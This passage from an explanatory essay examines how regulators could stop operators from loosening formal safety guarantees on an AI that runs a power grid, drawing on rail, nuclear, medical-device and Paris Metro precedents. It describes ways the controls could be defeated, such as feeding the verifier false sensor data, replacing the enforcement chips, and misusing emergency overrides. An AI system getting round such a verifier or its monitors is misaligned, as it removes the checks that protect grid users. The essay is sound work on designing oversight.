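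In the agency's example of a high-speed train, the required confidence is 99.9999999 per cent, so at most one emergency stop in a billion on dry rails should fall short. K_dry is about 0.8 and K_wet is 0.893, so with w at 0 the system relies on a little over 70 per cent of the train's normal emergency braking. A train company can't lower the required confidence, so if it wants a shorter braking distance it has to fit better brakes or show that its existing ones are more consistent.

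But the infrastructure manager of a busy railway has a reason to choose permissive values, because shorter braking distances let trains run closer together. DB Netz (2022), which then ran Germany's main rail network, set w to 1, removing the wet-rail reduction from the formula. This may be justified, since the agency allows a higher w where the rails offer more grip than the standard test conditions. However, DB Netz's letter lists its values without explaining them. The values are at least public, so a passenger group or a rival railway can ask about them.

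The separation also fails for trains whose make-up keeps changing, such as many freight trains. For these, the infrastructure manager can use correction factors to fit the braking curves to the old trackside signals. The European Railway Agency acknowledges that this leaves the reliability of the curves unquantified, and that railways couldn't agree on default values for the factors.

### Which changes need permission?

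A nuclear plant changes its equipment and procedures all the time, and the NRC would be overwhelmed if it had to approve every new pump. The regulation in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* lets a plant make a change on its own authority only if the change leaves the technical specifications in its licence alone and passes eight tests. A plant needs a licence amendment if the change would:

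- make an accident, or a malfunction of important equipment, more than minimally more likely or more harmful (four tests);
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result (two tests);
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- depart from the approved methods of safety analysis.

The last two tests would be particularly useful for a formal guarantee. Under similar rules, a grid operator would need approval to change a tolerance by any amount. It could revise its world model without new approval only if the results stayed essentially the same or became more cautious, or if the regulator had already approved the new method for that use. The nuclear rule also covers assumptions about how quickly staff respond, so an equivalent rule would apply to the control room that gradually stopped answering alarms within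 five minutes.

The plant decides whether a change passes the tests. It must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years, so a mistaken judgement can go unnoticed for some time. Small changes can also add up, because the plant must compare each one with a safety report that already includes the earlier changes. If a grid operator treated a 10 per cent increase in risk as minimal and made ten such changes in a row, the risk would be 2.6 times as high. A regulator could prevent this by also comparing every change with the original guarantee.

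The NRC now wants to relax this rule. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would let plants use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change some analysis methods without prior approval if they follow an accepted programme for testing their models and measuring uncertainty. The agency's reason, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, is that a plant may currently need a licence amendment just to adopt a more accurate method. In July the NRC's chairman hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

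The complaint about better methods is reasonable, but the proposal would move the NRC from checking individual models towards checking the process that produces them. German bank supervisors checked individual models, and the banks' default estimates were still too low. A grid regulator that adopted the approach proposed for the NRC would need to compare the operator's predictions with what later happened on the line.

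The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get changes approved in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its final guidance on the plans makers submit to do so. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised a device with its plan, the maker needs no new application to release updates that the plan covers, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Other modifications may still need a new application.

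A grid operator could use such a plan to raise a line's rating in cold weather once new temperature sensors had passed a stated test. This would make justified loosening quick and keep it within limits agreed beforehand. But the operator would write the plan and run the tests, so a vague plan could let it loosen the guarantee as much as it liked.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An operator that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. As in the FDA's scheme, changes to a learning system that the provider specified in advance don't count. But providers of AI for critical infrastructure generally carry out the assessment themselves, so they have to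 reconsider a change, but the rule doesn't give anyone else the power to refuse it.

### Making the equipment refuse

All of these rules work only if the operator obeys them. With technical enforcement, the power stations would ignore any instruction that didn't meet the approved specification. The design below is hypothetical, but its components are commonly used elsewhere.

The regulator would digitally sign the specification with a private key. Anyone could check the signature with the matching public key, but couldn't use that key to forge one. The verifier would check each of the AI's instructions against the signed specification and sign the ones that passed. A tamper-resistant chip at each power station would reject any instruction without the verifier's signature. Each signed instruction would have to name its recipient and expire after five minutes. Otherwise someone could save an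 instruction that was safe on a cold, windy night and send it again on a hot afternoon.

The hardware could also help protect the verifier. Some processors can produce a signed report containing a hash of the software they are running, a technique called remote attestation. The power stations could refuse instructions from a verifier whose software had changed.

A public log would then make it hard to change the specification in secret. The web already uses such logs. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and created false certificates for Google and others. Major browsers now require website certificates to appear in public logs designed so that nobody can quietly delete or rewrite an entry. Website owners can use the logs to discover false certificates, though the logs don't prevent them. With a log of grid specifications, customers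 and insurers could likewise notice that a cap had risen from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

Ammann wants ARIA's toolkit to keep a full history of each model and specification, and to be able to reject changes that lack a valid proof. She also raises the problem of showing outsiders that a proof applies to the system in use without exposing sensitive details. One of the six teams, from the University of Birmingham and the CISPA research centre in Germany, is working on privacy-preserving verification. If the team succeeds, a grid operator could prove it was following the logged specification without publishing a model that might help an attacker.

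Whoever holds the key that signs a safety specification can sign a weaker one as easily as a strong one. The regulator could reduce this danger by requiring three signatures to loosen a limit, from the operator, the regulator and the assigned checker, but only one to tighten it. The operator could then no longer loosen a limit alone, though a government that wanted more electricity for data centres might still put pressure on all three.

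The equipment also can't check whether the data it receives is true. An operator that fed the verifier a false line temperature would get valid signatures for dangerous instructions. And because the operator owns the power stations, it could replace a chip with one that accepted every instruction, so inspectors would still have to visit the stations.

### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

People agree more easily on what counts as good evidence before they know whom it will favour. The engine-shutdown thresholds for twin-engine airliners worked this way. A licence could state that the operator may apply for a looser cap only after its forecasts have matched the model for three years and its switches have passed a specified test.

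The licence could also tighten the cap automatically after a bad year. The operator would then have to show that the looser limit was safe before getting it back. Without such a rule, the regulator has to make the case for tightening the cap while the risk continues. The NRC took more than four years to act on the Crossflow meter.

Automatic tightening gives the operator a reason to hide overloads, so the count should come from meters that someone else controls. The rule could also penalize an operator for bad luck, or fail to trigger when there is a real problem if the threshold is too generous.

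A company that makes such a commitment to itself can withdraw it. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause AI development unilaterally, arguing that pausing alone while less careful competitors continued could leave the world less safe. Economists would call this time inconsistency, although Anthropic could say that its circumstances had changed.

A licence condition is harder to revise because the regulator has to agree. A financial penalty could make loosening it harder still. The operator of the invented line would gain about £1 million a year by moving to the 5 per cent cap, after its own losses from failures. It could deposit £10 million with a third party and forfeit the money if it loosened the cap without meeting the agreed criteria. It would then lose about ten years' worth of that gain. But a legislature can override a licence or a deposit. The EU, for example,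 has postponed its own rules for high-risk AI.

### Emergency overrides

Staff sometimes need to bypass a safeguard because the safeguard itself has failed. ETCS has an override that lets a driver pass a point where the system would normally make an emergency stop. On most German ETCS lines, DB Netz limits a train using the override to 40 km/h, and the emergency stop is suppressed for only 400 metres or 255 seconds. These limits let the driver move the train past a fault but not run a normal service.

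A grid override could have similar limits. It might let two members of staff send instructions directly for 30 minutes, with the line held below 950 megawatts. The gatekeeper would then take over again. The public log would record each use and the reason for it.

The regulator should also check the times of the overrides against electricity prices. If staff mostly use the override when equipment has failed, they are probably using it as intended. If they mostly use it on windy evenings, when the line's capacity is most valuable, they are probably using it to make money.

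### Paris Metro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in October 1998, shows that a formal guarantee can last for decades in commercial service. Conventional software, not AI, keeps its driverless trains a safe distance apart. The developers wrote that software using the B method. They stated in logic and set theory what the program must do, then turned this into working code in stages and proved that each stage was consistent with the one before.

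RATP, the company that runs the Metro, had learned in the 1980s to distrust testing. Its first computerised train-control system passed validation but behaved unsafely in trials on the track, and experts found the remaining faults through proofs done by hand. According to *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), the company then paid to develop tools for the B method and required its supplier to use them on line 14.

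The result was 86,000 lines of code in the programming language Ada. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that nobody had found a bug in it since the proof was finished, in testing or in more than twenty years of operation. Bonvoisin writes that by 2016 the software had never needed modification, although the line had been extended twice. Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of Line 14 in Paris* reports that a new automation system entered service on 26 February 2024, as part of a project to modernise the line and extend it again. By then the original had run for 25 years.

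Leuschel (2024) reports in *Programming in B* that Siemens adapted the Line 14 system for many other metro lines, and that about 100 lines use an Alstom product that also relies on the B method.

The pressure on RATP to accept weaker assurance came from procurement law. European competition rules stopped it from demanding the B method outright, so in its contracts it asked for that method or another with "equivalent proving capacity". The industry standard recommended formal methods but also allowed suppliers to rely on testing, and some chose tools that didn't produce proofs. RATP responded by learning to do its own proofs of the suppliers' software. Bonvoisin says that every time it did so, it found dangerous bugs that the earlier checks had missed.

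Keeping the guarantee also made financial sense. Bonvoisin, who headed the RATP division responsible for this work, estimates that replacing validation tests with proofs cut total validation effort by about a quarter. RATP would have to run the trains and answer for any accident, so it had good reason to want proofs that its suppliers might have preferred to skip.

An operator of a verified AI would be in a different position if its guarantee blocked profitable actions every day. Line 14's record is strong evidence that proven code can last, but weaker evidence about tolerances, because Bonvoisin doesn't discuss whether RATP ever changed the braking margins or the minimum distance between trains. RATP checks such configuration data separately on several other lines, using a tool that tests the data against written safety requirements. A grid regulator would need to do the same, because even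 a perfect program will enforce a wrong limit if it is given one.

### Which design stops what?

| How the guarantee loosens | Outside body sets the tolerance | Change control | Technical enforcement | Advance commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider tolerance or missing clause | Blocks it unless that body agrees | Requires approval | Blocks unsigned versions | Requires evidence chosen beforehand |
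| Limit turned into a price | Helps only if that body also sets the price | Requires approval if the rules cover prices | Reveals a changed price, but not a rising shadow price | Can tighten the limit if flows exceed it too often |
| More optimistic world model | Little help | Requires approval | Reveals the change but can't judge it | Can tighten the cap if predictions fail |
| Use outside the proof's conditions | Little help | Helps only if the operator reports it | Helps if sensors detect the new conditions | Little help until failures appear |
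| Weaker monitor or outdated certificate | Little help | Requires approval | Blocks software that doesn't match the certificate | Little help until failures appear |
| Bypass of the verifier | Little help | Helps only if the operator obeys | Blocks it on the channels covered | Can limit the number of overrides |
| Specification weak from the start | May expose gaps during consultation | Little help | Little help | Can tighten the cap after incidents |

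Technical enforcement is the only design that physically prevents a bypass, but it can't determine whether a new world model is too optimistic. Change control can have an expert review that model, but only if the operator admits that the model has changed. An operator with a lot to gain would look for the weakness in any single design, so a regulator would need to combine the designs.

### One request under the combined rules

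Suppose the public has accepted a limit of one blackout in 500 years on the invented line, and its operator applies to raise the cap from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The looser cap would let the AI plan for another 14 megawatts, worth about £800,000 a year, and would raise expected overloads from three hours a year to nine. The model predicts one blackout in about 550 years at the new cap, so the request appears to meet the public limit.

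Because the request changes a tolerance, the operator can't approve it alone. The regulator assigns a checker at random, who checks the request against the criteria in the licence. The operator's forecasts have matched the model for three years, which meets the first criterion.

The next criterion covers what happens after an overload. The model assumes that one overload hour in 50 trips the line, and that one trip in 100 spreads into a blackout. Pooled reports from similar lines show 30 trips in 1,500 overload hours, which is one in 50, but a sample of that size is also consistent with a rate as high as one in 37. The operator has staged 300 trips on a test rig, and none spread. If the rig behaves like the real grid, this supports a rate below one in 100 with 95 per cent confidence.

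If both rates are at the high end of these ranges, a 0.3 per cent cap would lead to a blackout about every 410 years, which is more often than the public limit allows. A 0.2 per cent cap would lead to one about every 615 years. The checker therefore recommends 0.2 per cent, which would earn the operator an extra £500,000 a year. The operator can apply again when it has more evidence.

The operator, the checker and the regulator all sign the new specification, and the public log records the change along with the original 0.1 per cent cap. The verifier starts using the new version, and the power stations accept the instructions it signs. The AI's first year under the new specification is a trial. The model predicts six overload hours in that year, and the cap will return to 0.1 per cent if independent meters record more than 12.

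If the model is right and overloads occur independently, the chance of a false alarm is less than 1 per cent. Within the year, the trial has about a 91 per cent chance of detecting a true rate three times the prediction, but only about a 42 per cent chance of detecting one twice the prediction, so the regulator should keep counting overloads after the trial ends. Overloads may come in clusters, for example during a heatwave, which would make false alarms more common.

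The rules can't stop a company that wants to build a data centre from complaining that the process took too long, or from asking the government for an exemption. But the government would have to grant any exemption publicly, and anyone could compare the new cap with the evidence that the checker had found too weak to support 0.3 per cent.
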